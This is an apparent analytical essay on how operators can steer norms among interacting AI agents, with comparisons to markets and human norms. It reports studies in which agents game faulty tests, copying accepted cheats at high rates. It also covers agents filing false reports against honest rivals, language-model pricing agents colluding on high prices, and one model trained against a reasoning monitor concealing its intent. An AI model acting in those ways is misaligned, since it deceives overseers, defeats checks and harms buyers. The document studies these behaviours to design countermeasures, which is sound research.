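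A developer could try to get around this by training its agents to disclose honestly in all circumstances. These agents would form a committed minority, but the developer's customers would lose money, because an honest agent earns nothing when it meets one that withholds information. Unless the rest of the population quickly switched to disclosing, customers would move to a rival's agents and the minority would shrink. The marketplace operator's promise described in 2.1 would cover the customers' losses, making it easier for the developer to keep honest agents on the market until the others follow.

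## Steering by changing what agents see, gain and lose

The operator of a platform where agents interact can change the setting without changing the agents. A marketplace operator, for example, decides what agents see of one another, what happens to those that misbehave, and who deals with whom. One such change is to promise agents payments. Others may require only a line of text, but agents can respond to them in ways the operator did not intend.

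### One visible cheat

Teams of coding agents often share a record of their work, where each agent can read what the others have submitted. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) varied the contents of such records in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round in which it submitted work. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid preregistered every experiment, committing to its design and predictions in writing beforehand.

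Each agent received a programming problem and some visible tests, one of which had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

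GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams of 4 and 16 agents, 33% cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. Vaid found that the cause was a sentence in the instructions. Only teams were told that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68.

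Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The problems themselves may explain part of this gap, because a record contains a cheat only if the problem has already tempted someone. Vaid avoided this difficulty in a later experiment by planting the cheats:

| Share of agents that cheated | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
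|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

In the naming game, a committed minority usually had to reach a critical size before the others followed, but here a single example caused most of the harm.

All the OpenAI models and two small open models cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test all 84 times. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and the ranking may depend on the set-up. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

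### Permission or method

An accepted cheat could spread because agents take its label as permission. It could also spread because the record gives them working code that passes the faulty test, which honest programs cannot do. An operator would correct the labels in the first case and hide the code in the second.

Vaid found good evidence that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission to cheat. The sentence about acceptance raised cheating even though it didn't show agents how to cheat. In another experiment, Vaid left an accepted cheat in view but added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, and copying fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid also checked a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, for the internal pattern that appears when it is told that cheating is permitted. The pattern was stronger when the model saw a cheat labelled as accepted than when it saw the same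 cheat without the label, but the margins of error overlap.

Permission cannot fully explain the copying, because most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Showing single agents a working cheat with no author or label also raised cheating, from 4 of 60 cases to 12 of 60.

Of the agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. Neither explanation fits this result, because nobody had shown these agents a cheat or approved one. The agents that cheated may have concluded that honest work would not pass.

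### What reduced cheating and what only caught it

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. About the same share cheated in the first round of the team experiment, when the record was empty. Seeing the rejected cheat may therefore have done little to encourage cheating, but the reviewer's verdict did not stop agents from cheating either.

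Other measures changed what agents did, some much more than others:

| Measure | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat warning from an honest agent, cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |
| Note that the test is faulty (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 44% |
| Note that the test is faulty (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 95% | 81% |
| Line reversing the acceptance after an audit | 96% | 68% |
| Notice that the record is for information only (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 80% |
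| Honest agent's note in the record, cheat accepted | 96% | 93% |

Warnings work much better before a cheat has been accepted. In a direct comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat had no label, but 82% cheated after the same warning when the cheat had already been accepted. A second warning reduced cheating further. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

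Cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. Starting a new agent for each task may therefore be an easy way to limit this carryover.

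Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one programming problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. It was 44% among those with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the share was only 12% after three rounds. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

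Vaid describes the accepted cheat as providing a group norm, but the agents did not reward or punish one another to keep the cheating going. An automatic test accepted the cheats regardless of what teammates thought. Agents copied a cheat in 84 of 84 cases when the record presented it as a teammate's, and still did so in 72 of 84 when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. If a norm has to be socially maintained, most of this is copying in response to a badly designed check, and the obvious remedy is to repair the check.

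Vaid suggests that the operator of the shared workspace accept a submission only after it passes hidden tests, though someone has to write the tests and they delay the work. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but nobody has tested this. Hu and colleagues found that code review reduced the number of cheats a team delivered, but the reviewing agents also rejected some genuine solutions.

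Agents may adapt by hiding what they do. Vaid cites an experiment in which developers trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning. The model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed its intent. An agent that competes with its teammates could also post false warnings. Vaid's honest agents had no reason to do so, but agents in a market often would have one.

### False reports against competitors

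In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026, ICML) studied what happens when competing agents can report one another. An operator writes the norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, into every agent's prompt, so their content is legislated. The researchers varied how reports lead to penalties.

The researchers simulated three settings. Marketing agents wrote posts and competed for users' votes, chatbots competed to give the better answer to the same request, and fishing firms shared a lake that they could exhaust. Any agent could report another, and an agent that the operator removed earned nothing more. Half the agents in each setting were well behaved. Of the badly behaved half, some ran on a model fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Others were prompted to win at all costs and, in some versions, to misuse the reports.

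Under the simplest mechanism, a single report removed its target. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the fine-tuned bad agents soon filed false reports against competitors, though nobody had trained or told them to, and the operator removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations. This makes sense because a rival that overfishes leaves fewer fish for every firm, whereas in a contest for votes an honest rival is as much of an obstacle as a dishonest one.

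Having a small language model check each report helped, but agents still faced no penalty for false reports. Removing agents whose reports were rejected fixed that, but it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake.

Ye and Steinhardt therefore gave each agent a reliability score. If the checker has confirmed v of an agent's reports and rejected f of them, its reliability is

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

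A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the operator adds the reporter's reliability to the target's suspicion score, and checks the target once that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check. After one false report, the agent's reliability falls to 1/2, so its next report triggers a check only if another agent reports the same target.

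This version has a loophole. An agent that files two accurate reports for every false one can keep its reliability at 2/3 indefinitely. The final mechanism closes the loophole by making each false report count for more than the last. With a penalty factor of 3, the first counts as 3 false reports, the second as 6 and the third as 9. After 20 accurate and 10 false reports, an agent's reliability falls to 0.12. But honest mistakes also become harder to recover from. An agent needs 6 accurate reports to return to 2/3 after one false report, 18 after two and 36 after three.

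The table shows how well each mechanism separated bad agents from good ones. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random. The three middle columns cover the fine-tuned bad agents, and the last column gives the lowest score across all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

| What the operator does with a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest of 12 |
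|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checks it first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Checks it and removes false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Weighs it by reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Weighs it by reliability, with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

No mechanism was always best, but the one with escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. It also needed less checking than the plain check in 8 of them, because the operator can ignore agents with a poor record. A platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agents it will face has good reason to choose escalating penalties.

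These scores measure which agents the operator removed, not whether the remaining agents behaved better. The mechanism may work mainly by changing which agents are in the population. If so, an owner whose agent has lost its reputation could undermine it by opening a new account and starting again at 2/3. No new agents could join the simulated populations, so the simulations did not test this. On Moltbook, where each owner had almost 90 registered accounts on average, a reputation attached to an account would be worth very little.

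### Voting and imitation at a shared lake

Penalties can also come from the agents themselves. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated groups that harvest a resource that regrows, such as fish in a lake. Each agent can give up some of its own gains to punish another, and sees how some of the others have fared. The group votes each round on a shared harvesting rule. The agents have to learn from what happens, whereas most such experiments give them a table of payoffs.

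Gupta and colleagues first ran the simulation with simple programs in place of language models. When they switched off punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation collapsed faster. This is the test of social maintenance, and the programs' restraint passed it. With language models, they instead removed the vote, the information about others' results, or both:

| What agents had besides their own experience | Average rounds before collapse |
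|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Information about others' results | 17.6 |
| A vote on a shared rule | 27.1 |

The simulation stopped after 50 rounds, and a group also counted as collapsed once any agent starved.

Information about who was doing well hardly helped on its own. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents imitate short-term winners, which at a lake may be the agents that overfish. An operator that publishes a leaderboard might therefore spread the behavior it wants to discourage. Voting helped much more, especially in groups whose agents started out selfish. With voting alone, those groups lasted 38.2 rounds. Agents that vote are legislating for themselves, since everyone receives the winning text, but the text carries no fixed penalty.

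Voting requires the operator to add only two short prompts per agent each round, but its effect depends on the model. With a vote alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds and the others 32.3. These models are also old now. Restraint can also go too far. When the resource regrew quickly, some groups that started out altruistic took so little that an agent starved.

### When agents punish the punishers

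Agents lose something when they punish others, so each would rather someone else did it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed that a norm may need support from a metanorm, under which members also punish those who fail to punish. Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, looked for metanorms among seven agents running on GPT-4.

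Each agent took a test and could cheat, which raised its score from about 50 to about 80. The agents then saw all the results and discussed them, and during the discussion any agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. With these numbers, cheating lowers an agent's expected score once the chance of being punished exceeds one third (30/90). An agent gains nothing by punishing another unless it might itself be punished for doing nothing. If the chance of that exceeds two ninths (20/90), it loses fewer points on average by punishing.

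The same penalties could as easily protect cheaters. Horiguchi and colleagues ran ten discussions among agents whose prompts described them as bold and vengeful. In two, almost everyone cheated, and the agents punished those that had punished cheating, because they judged such punishment disruptive. In two others, an honest agent punished a cheater and another cheater retaliated. In two more, nobody punished anyone.

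The experiment used one early model, and the prompts told the agents how vengeful to be. The punishment of punishers, which the paper presents as a kind of metanorm, is the reverse of Axelrod's. Still, the finding agrees with a theoretical result by Boyd and Richerson, cited in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group.

Giving agents a way to punish one another therefore requires little of an operator, since the agents spend their own resources on it, but it only strengthens whatever most of them already support. Agents can also punish too much. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, agents running on Gemini punished so often that they lost resources. An operator can prevent retaliation by letting only a central program impose penalties, as a public governance graph does, but then the operator has to detect violations itself.

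### Making speed worthless

Penalties do not help where agents cannot impose them, as in the trading firms' race for speed. Budish, Cramton and Shim blame that race on the design of the market in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015).

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When news changes the value of a share, the offers already on the exchange are briefly out of date. The first firm to react can trade at the old price before the firm that made the offer withdraws it. Being first by any margin wins the whole profit, so firms race to react. A new cable between Chicago and New York cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon made the cable obsolete at 8.5 milliseconds. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found about one such race per minute for each share in London's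 FTSE 100 index. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges hold batch auctions, collecting orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matching them all at a single price. Suppose one firm is 10 millionths of a second faster than another. In a continuous market, it wins every race between them. In a batch auction, its speed matters only if news arrives so late in the interval that the slower firm just misses the deadline, which happens about one time in 10,000. Otherwise both orders arrive in time, and the firms compete on price. Exchanges that use this design don't need a norm against speed, because firms gain little from being faster.

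A regulator or an exchange could make this change, but exchanges have a reason not to, because they earn money by selling faster access. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) uses a model to show that this incentive can keep an inefficient design in place. Trading firms could also move their business to an exchange that still trades continuously.

Evidence from real markets is limited and disputed. The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. One measure of trading costs, the effective spread, rose sharply on the day of the switch and stayed at the higher level. But the switch coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) presents the switch as a success, citing lower spreads and more than twice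 as many shares on offer near the current price. Citadel Securities is a trading firm with an interest in the outcome.

### Rewarding the seller that cuts its price

An online marketplace has similar control over pricing programs, because it decides which sellers buyers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut their prices. They analysed the rules in theory and then tested them in simulations with Q-learning programs.

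In theory, simple rules of this kind can help buyers greatly, even when sellers are extremely patient and want to collude. But the simulated programs were harder to deal with. Johnson and colleagues found that the platform may need rules that take account of past behaviour and do not treat all sellers alike, so that the programs cannot take turns serving buyers and split the profit.

For example, suppose two sellers each have a cost of 1 per item, 100 buyers arrive each round, and the platform shows buyers only the cheapest seller. If the sellers take turns at being cheapest, at a price just below 2, each earns about 100 every other round, or 50 per round. Either could earn more by undercutting the other, but only until the other retaliated. Now suppose the platform keeps showing the seller that cuts its price first, unless the rival undercuts it by at least 0.6. A seller that cuts its price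 to 1.6 then earns 60 per round from then on, because the rival would have to sell at cost to replace it. That is more than the 50 from taking turns, so the sellers no longer have a reason to take turns, and buyers pay 1.6 instead of almost 2.

The rule works by making retaliation useless, and retaliation was what kept the price high. But it also favours one seller over another that might be just as good, and the losing seller's owner could reasonably resent that. Johnson and colleagues found that such rules can benefit both platforms and buyers, so a platform has more reason to adopt them than an exchange has to adopt batch auctions. Sellers might adapt by opening several accounts and alternating between them. Q-learning programs are also much simpler than language models, which could read the platform's rules and look for a way round them.

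### Choosing who meets whom

An operator can also change the pairing of agents. In the A/B game, honesty (A) needs two thirds of the population behind it because agents meet at random. Suppose the operator instead pairs each agent with one that makes the same choice in a share r of encounters, and pairs at random in the rest. Honest agents then meet one another more often, and honesty is the better choice when

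p > (2 − 4r)/(3(1 − r))

where p is again the honest share of the population. If r is 0.2, the threshold falls from two thirds to one half. If r is above 0.5, honesty is the better choice however few agents are honest, provided that they can find one another. Even in the prisoner's dilemma version, where withholding from an honest partner yields 5, general honesty becomes stable once r exceeds one third.

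The operator pays nothing for this, but it has to know which agents are honest. It would probably judge them by their past deals, so an agent could be honest in small deals to get an honest partner it can cheat in a large one. New agents have no past deals to judge.

The effect of the wider network of contacts on norms is less clear. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 34% of agents when links were random and 26% when an agent's neighbours were also linked to one another. The experiment had little power to detect such a difference, so it could be due to chance. The difference does fit the simulations in which committed agents overturned a convention more easily by moving between neighbourhoods. Keeping groups separate may slow the spread of bad habits, but it would presumably slow the spread of good ones too.

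*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) tests a system that traces violations to the agents responsible and then changes their rewards, alters their programming or slows their connections. In simulations of up to 100 learning agents, the typical reduction in harmful interactions was 11.9%, with almost no loss of welfare. Alqithami also proves that the share of harmful interactions will stay below 100% if the interventions cost more than an adversary stands to gain, but this guarantee is weak because a share of 99% would satisfy it.

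A planner with a fixed budget may have to choose between paying agents to behave well and paying them to connect. Dasaratha and Shah (2026), in *Network Interventions*, analyse this choice for cases such as firms doing research, where one firm's effort makes its partners' efforts more productive. If firms choose their own partners and value the connection for its own sake, the planner should pay only for effort, because the firms will then strengthen their connections without being paid to. If a connection is a burden in itself, the planner should not pay two connected firms for their effort without also paying for the link between them. If connections form without regard to these considerations, paying only for links can be best. The model does not cover AI agents, but a marketplace operator also has to consider whether its agents choose their own partners.

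## Whether the norms would serve people, and who decides

The agents that follow a norm sustain it, but the people it affects may have no part in it. Suppose two sellers' agents supply 100 buyers with an item that costs 6 to provide, and each agent can charge either 10 or 9. If both charge 10, they split the buyers equally and each earns 200 per round. If both charge 9, each earns 150. If only one charges 9, it gets all the buyers and earns 300, while the other earns nothing.

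In a single round, charging 9 earns an agent more whatever its rival charges. Over many rounds, the agents can hold the price at 10 by punishing whoever undercuts. An undercutter earns 300 instead of 200 in that round, a gain of 100. If its rival then charges 9 for three rounds, the undercutter loses 50 in each, or 150 in all, so undercutting loses money overall. Charging 9 in every round is also an equilibrium, so the high price is a norm that the agents maintain by how they react to each other, and a different norm could replace it. The high price costs buyers an extra 100 per round.

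### How pricing programs reach high prices

Programs can learn this kind of norm without instruction. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) paired Q-learning programs that chose among 15 prices by trial and error and remembered only the previous round. On a scale from 0% for competitive profit to 100% for monopoly profit, the programs reached 70% to 90%, depending on how they learned. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. In more than 95% of cases, the temporary price war that followed made the cut unprofitable. Programs that gave little weight to future profits charged close to competitive prices, as expected if the threat of punishment kept prices up. Learning was slow, taking about 850,000 rounds at middling settings.

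Language models need no such training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting collusion, and let them set prices for 300 rounds. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and with one wording of the instructions their profits came close to a monopoly's. The researchers also returned the market to an earlier state and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, so the plans' statements about avoiding price wars were one cause of the high prices. A 2026 revision reports that the main results hold with GPT-5.2.

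Some firms already use such tools. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, and cite a study in which firms that adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster than other firms did. The faster increase could reflect collusion or simply better pricing.

An agent can fear a price war that its rival would never start, so Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether sellers would actually punish a price cut. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's next prices with those in the original. A seller maximizing only its immediate profit would also match roughly 30% to 45% of the cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment.

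Of nine language-model agents that had no training for the market, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, matching a 10% cut in full. But it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. Most of the other agents seemed to follow crude habits. When the researchers multiplied every price by ten, which should make no difference, six of seven agents changed how far above the competitive level they priced.

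These results weaken part of the earlier evidence. Fish and colleagues found that an agent's price tends to follow its rival's previous price, and read this as consistent with reward and punishment. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent whose objective covered only the current round, which gave it no reason to punish. But their sessions were shorter, and they did not retest GPT-4.

Two markets can have similar prices and profits but differ in whether a seller would gain by cutting its price. Tran and Yu trained small models against scripted rivals and then paired each model with a copy of itself. Models trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high, as did most of those trained against a rival that kept undercutting. Both kinds of pair charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Pairs trained against the copying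 rival didn't react to a price cut, so a cut would have been profitable. Pairs trained against the undercutting rival matched cuts, which made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

The buyers in the example lose 100 per round whether punishment or habit keeps the price at 10, but the two cases need different remedies. Protecting undercutters from retaliation helps only if punishment is the cause. If the cause is habit, the steerer has to get a seller to try charging 9, perhaps by changing its instructions or retraining it.

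### The outcome that learning favours

If both prices can last, the way agents learn may decide between them. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, analyse players that each hold a belief about how the others behave and respond to it almost optimally. A player tests its belief from time to time and replaces it if the evidence contradicts it. Even when the belief passes, the player sometimes tries a new one, with probability

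ξ^f(V)

where V is the player's long-run payoff, f is an increasing function and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. A higher payoff makes the exponent larger and the probability smaller, so players that are doing well rarely experiment.

Suppose f gives a seller a score of 2 when the price is 10 and 1.5 when it is 9, and ξ is 0.01. After a passed test, a seller experiments one time in 10,000 at the high price and one time in 1,000 at the low price. Experiments disrupt whatever the sellers have settled on, so the low price is ten times as exposed to disruption. This ratio grows without limit as ξ shrinks toward zero.

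The player with the lowest payoff experiments most. Wang and Wu prove that when experiments and testing errors are very rare, play therefore stays almost entirely in the equilibria where the worst-off player does best. Any fairness in this extends only to the players, who in the pricing example are all sellers. The worst-off seller gets 200 at the high price and 150 at the low one, so the rule favours the high price of 10, without taking into account what buyers pay.

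Agents also need memory in order to punish. In the example, they have to remember three rounds, because a shorter punishment would not outweigh the 100 gained by undercutting. Wang and Wu prove that longer memory never lowers the payoff that learning selects for the worst-off player, and may raise it. An operator who lengthens agents' memories to protect a convention from attackers could therefore also help sellers collude.

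Wang and Wu call collusion inevitable when firms are patient, remember enough, observe one another accurately and use suitable learning settings. Their theorem covers firms that choose quantities, and the learning method requires firms to know the game and coordinate their periods of testing. The theorem is a counterexample to the idea that agents left to learn for themselves will find the norm that is best for everyone, though it does not predict how language models will behave.

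### The drift argument

The buyers in the example still have some power, because the sellers earn nothing if they stop buying. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could erode this kind of power throughout society. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function.
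3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Drift in one system spreads to others, for instance when companies use their wealth to shape laws.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, perhaps permanently.

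The third step is the most important one for norms. A variation on the pricing example shows how it could work. Suppose some of the 100 buyers are people who will pay up to 12, and the rest are AI agents buying for automated businesses that will pay up to 14. The two sellers can hold any price they like. At 12 everyone buys, and the sellers earn 600 between them. At 14 they lose all the people but earn 8 from each remaining buyer. With 50 people in the market, the sellers would earn only 400 at 14, so they keep the price at 12. Once fewer than 25 of the buyers are people, the sellers earn more than 600 at 14, so they raise the price and people can no longer afford the item. The sellers' agents have the same goal throughout, but they no longer need human customers to achieve it.

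Culture is a closer parallel to norms among agents. Kulveit and colleagues point out that customs have so far depended on people to practice them and pass them on, so a custom that badly harmed its community tended to disappear along with the community. A norm among AI agents could survive even if it harmed people, as long as it did not harm the agents.

Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People shared its conversations online, the conversations entered developers' training data, and models from other companies now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small and people did much of the spreading, so Sydney is a better example of how such a pattern might persist than of people losing control.

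The later steps are more speculative. Whoever owns the sellers' agents receives the profit. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich through ownership or redistribution, but argue that they could still lose their say over where the economy goes. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from 2026, objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose influence. If the disruption they describe also damaged the industries that build and power AI, the process might stall before the last step. But a stall at that point would not help the people priced out in the example, who lose out at the third step.

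### Inherited values and a place in the game

One reply to the drift argument is that agents start with human values because they learn from human text and from developers who train them to behave well. In *The Mores of Machines*, Dias (2026) compares the agents to the first settlers of New England, whose beliefs, according to the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, shaped American laws and habits long afterwards. Dias therefore thinks early efforts such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude are extremely important. Agents on Moltbook wrote affectionate posts about "my human", and Dias attributes the site's friendly tone largely to the Claude models behind many of those agents.

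That example is weak, because the phrase "my human" came from the site's own instructions. Dias also acknowledges that interaction can reverse agents' individual tendencies, as the naming-game experiments showed. The values that agents inherit may not favour outsiders anyway. Business writing is full of advice to avoid price wars, and an agent that follows it keeps prices high. Fish and colleagues say that nobody knows what in a model's training makes it avoid price wars. They suggest that future models could learn to collude from published court cases and research on collusion.

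A related reply is that competition itself produces good values, but whether the traits it produces help people depends on whom the agents cooperate with. In *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, the blogger elsiejang1 summarises a talk by the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that natural selection has repeatedly produced cooperation, reciprocity and the punishment of cheats. The same may well happen among AI agents. Two sellers that hold the price at 10 already show all three traits, but they cooperate with each other, not with their customers.

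A more promising reply is to include the affected people in the game. If the buyers' agents were also players that learned by Wang and Wu's rule, the worst-off players would probably be buyers. Suppose each buyer values the item at 12, and so gains 2 at a price of 10 and 3 at a price of 9. Learning would then favour 9, provided both prices were still equilibria in the larger game and the same function f applied to everyone. A designer can also give some players a different f, so that they experiment more readily and learning favours the outcomes that suit them.

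Buyers' agents could also organise a boycott. If only one buyer refuses to pay 10, that buyer loses 2 and changes nothing. If all 100 refuse for one round, they lose 200 in total and the sellers lose 400. If the price then falls to 9, the buyers recover their loss within two rounds. But each buyer would rather keep buying while the others refuse, so the buyers need a norm of their own to sustain the boycott.

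People can fare badly even when agents represent them. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening when rival reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their own users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people cannot get a meal while tables stand empty. Nobody has given the agents a reason to consider diners other than their own users. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite work by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and sellers, without any agreement, learned strategies that together exploited the biases of language models shopping for consumers. A buyer whose agent has such biases may be worse off than one who shops in person.

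People could instead have a veto, such as the right to approve every price increase. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken such a veto, because a firm that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. A veto that binds every seller avoids that problem, but the people who hold it have to remain able to judge. In another of Trivedi and colleagues' scenarios, radiologists have the final word over a diagnostic system, but their review comes to add little. They stop noticing the errors the system misses, and the system learns from their approvals.

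### What to count as welfare

A steerer who wants norms to serve human welfare has to decide what that means. If every buyer values the item at 12, the two prices compare as follows:

| | Both sellers charge 10 | Both sellers charge 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to each buyer | 2 | 3 |
| Gain to all buyers | 200 | 300 |
| Gain to each seller | 200 | 150 |
| Total gain | 600 | 600 |

Measured by **total gain**, the two prices are equally good, because the norm only moves 100 from the buyers to the sellers. That changes if ten of the buyers would pay at most 9.50. At a price of 10 they don't buy, and the total gain is 540. At 9 they do, and it is 575. The price of 9 is then better by this measure, but only because it avoids the ten lost sales. The amount the other 90 buyers overpay at 10 doesn't affect the total.

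A steerer who cares most about the worst-off prefers 9, because the buyers gain 3 instead of 2. Wang and Wu's rule also gives priority to the worst-off, but it selects 10 because it includes only sellers. The gain from one purchase also doesn't show who is badly off overall. If the sellers are struggling market traders and the buyers are wealthy companies, a steerer concerned about the worst-off could prefer 10 even when counting everyone.

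**Consent** gives a less clear answer. Buyers pay 10 voluntarily, but none of them agreed that sellers should punish price cuts. Sellers would not agree to a price of 9, because each would lose 50. If everyone affected has to agree to a change, whichever norm already exists will stay.

Compensation can break this deadlock only if one side gains more from the change than the other loses. In the original example, the buyers would have to hand over their entire saving. With the ten lost sales, moving to 9 gains the buyers 95 and costs the sellers 60, so the buyers could compensate the sellers in full and still be 35 better off.

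elsiejang1 describes a more demanding idea of consent from the researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan, in which the people affected negotiate the norms for each role that an AI system plays. This would give buyers a voice in how selling agents behave. But negotiation still needs a fallback for cases where nobody will give way, and whoever chooses the fallback has a strong influence on the result.

The last approach is to **prevent named harms** without ranking everything else. If the list of harms includes punishing a rival for cutting its price, the norm in the example is unacceptable. But the list would still allow two sellers to charge 10 out of habit, although their buyers lose just as much. Listing excessive prices instead would rule out both cases, but somebody would have to decide whether 9 is also excessive when the item costs the sellers only 6.

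The choice also determines what evidence a steerer needs. Sales records are enough to detect a high price, but detecting punishment requires something like Tran and Yu's copied market. For most steerers, I would start with a short list of named harms, because outsiders can read and dispute it. The list will miss any harm nobody has thought of, so the steerer should also track whether the norm leaves people outside it worse off.

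### Steering towards a worse norm

Someone steering norms with the right goal can still choose the wrong norm. Honest disclosure was the better outcome in the A/B game, where two agents needed each other's information to find a good deal, but it can do harm between rival sellers. If both honestly disclose what they will charge tomorrow, each can spot undercutting sooner, which makes it easier to hold the price at 10. An operator who rewarded honesty across a whole marketplace might help buyers in one part of it and hurt them in another.

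Pushing prices as low as possible can also backfire. Suppose each seller has fixed costs of 100 per round and the agents can now charge less than 9. At 9, each seller makes 50 after fixed costs. At 7, each loses 50, and one of them will eventually leave. The remaining seller then has no competitor, and buyers may pay more than 10.

Mistakes of this kind are serious because a successfully steered norm lasts. That is a reason to wait, but elsiejang1 describes an unresolved disagreement about when to intervene. Early interference could do damage if competition among agents produces cooperation by itself, but waiting is the greater risk if a network of agents could become dangerous before anyone noticed.

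Wang and Wu's result suggests that waiting is riskiest when the people affected are outside the game, because learning can then entrench a norm they would never have chosen. When everyone affected is represented, there is more reason to let the agents experiment first. A steerer that acts early can limit the damage by starting with a small part of the market and measuring the effects on outsiders as well as on the agents. But group size can change which norm wins, so a small trial is not a complete safeguard.

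### Steering as unannounced power

The main objection to steering concerns authority rather than competence:

1. Anyone who deliberately shapes what happens to other people owes them an explanation and a way to object.
2. Steering can change what people pay, or how agents treat them, without any declared rule.
3. Without a declared rule, the people affected may not know that anyone intervened, let alone whom to complain to.
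4. So steering exercises power without meeting the obligations that come with it.

Planted agents are an obvious example. elsiejang1 similarly argues that whoever builds the infrastructure for governing agents has real power and needs democratic approval.

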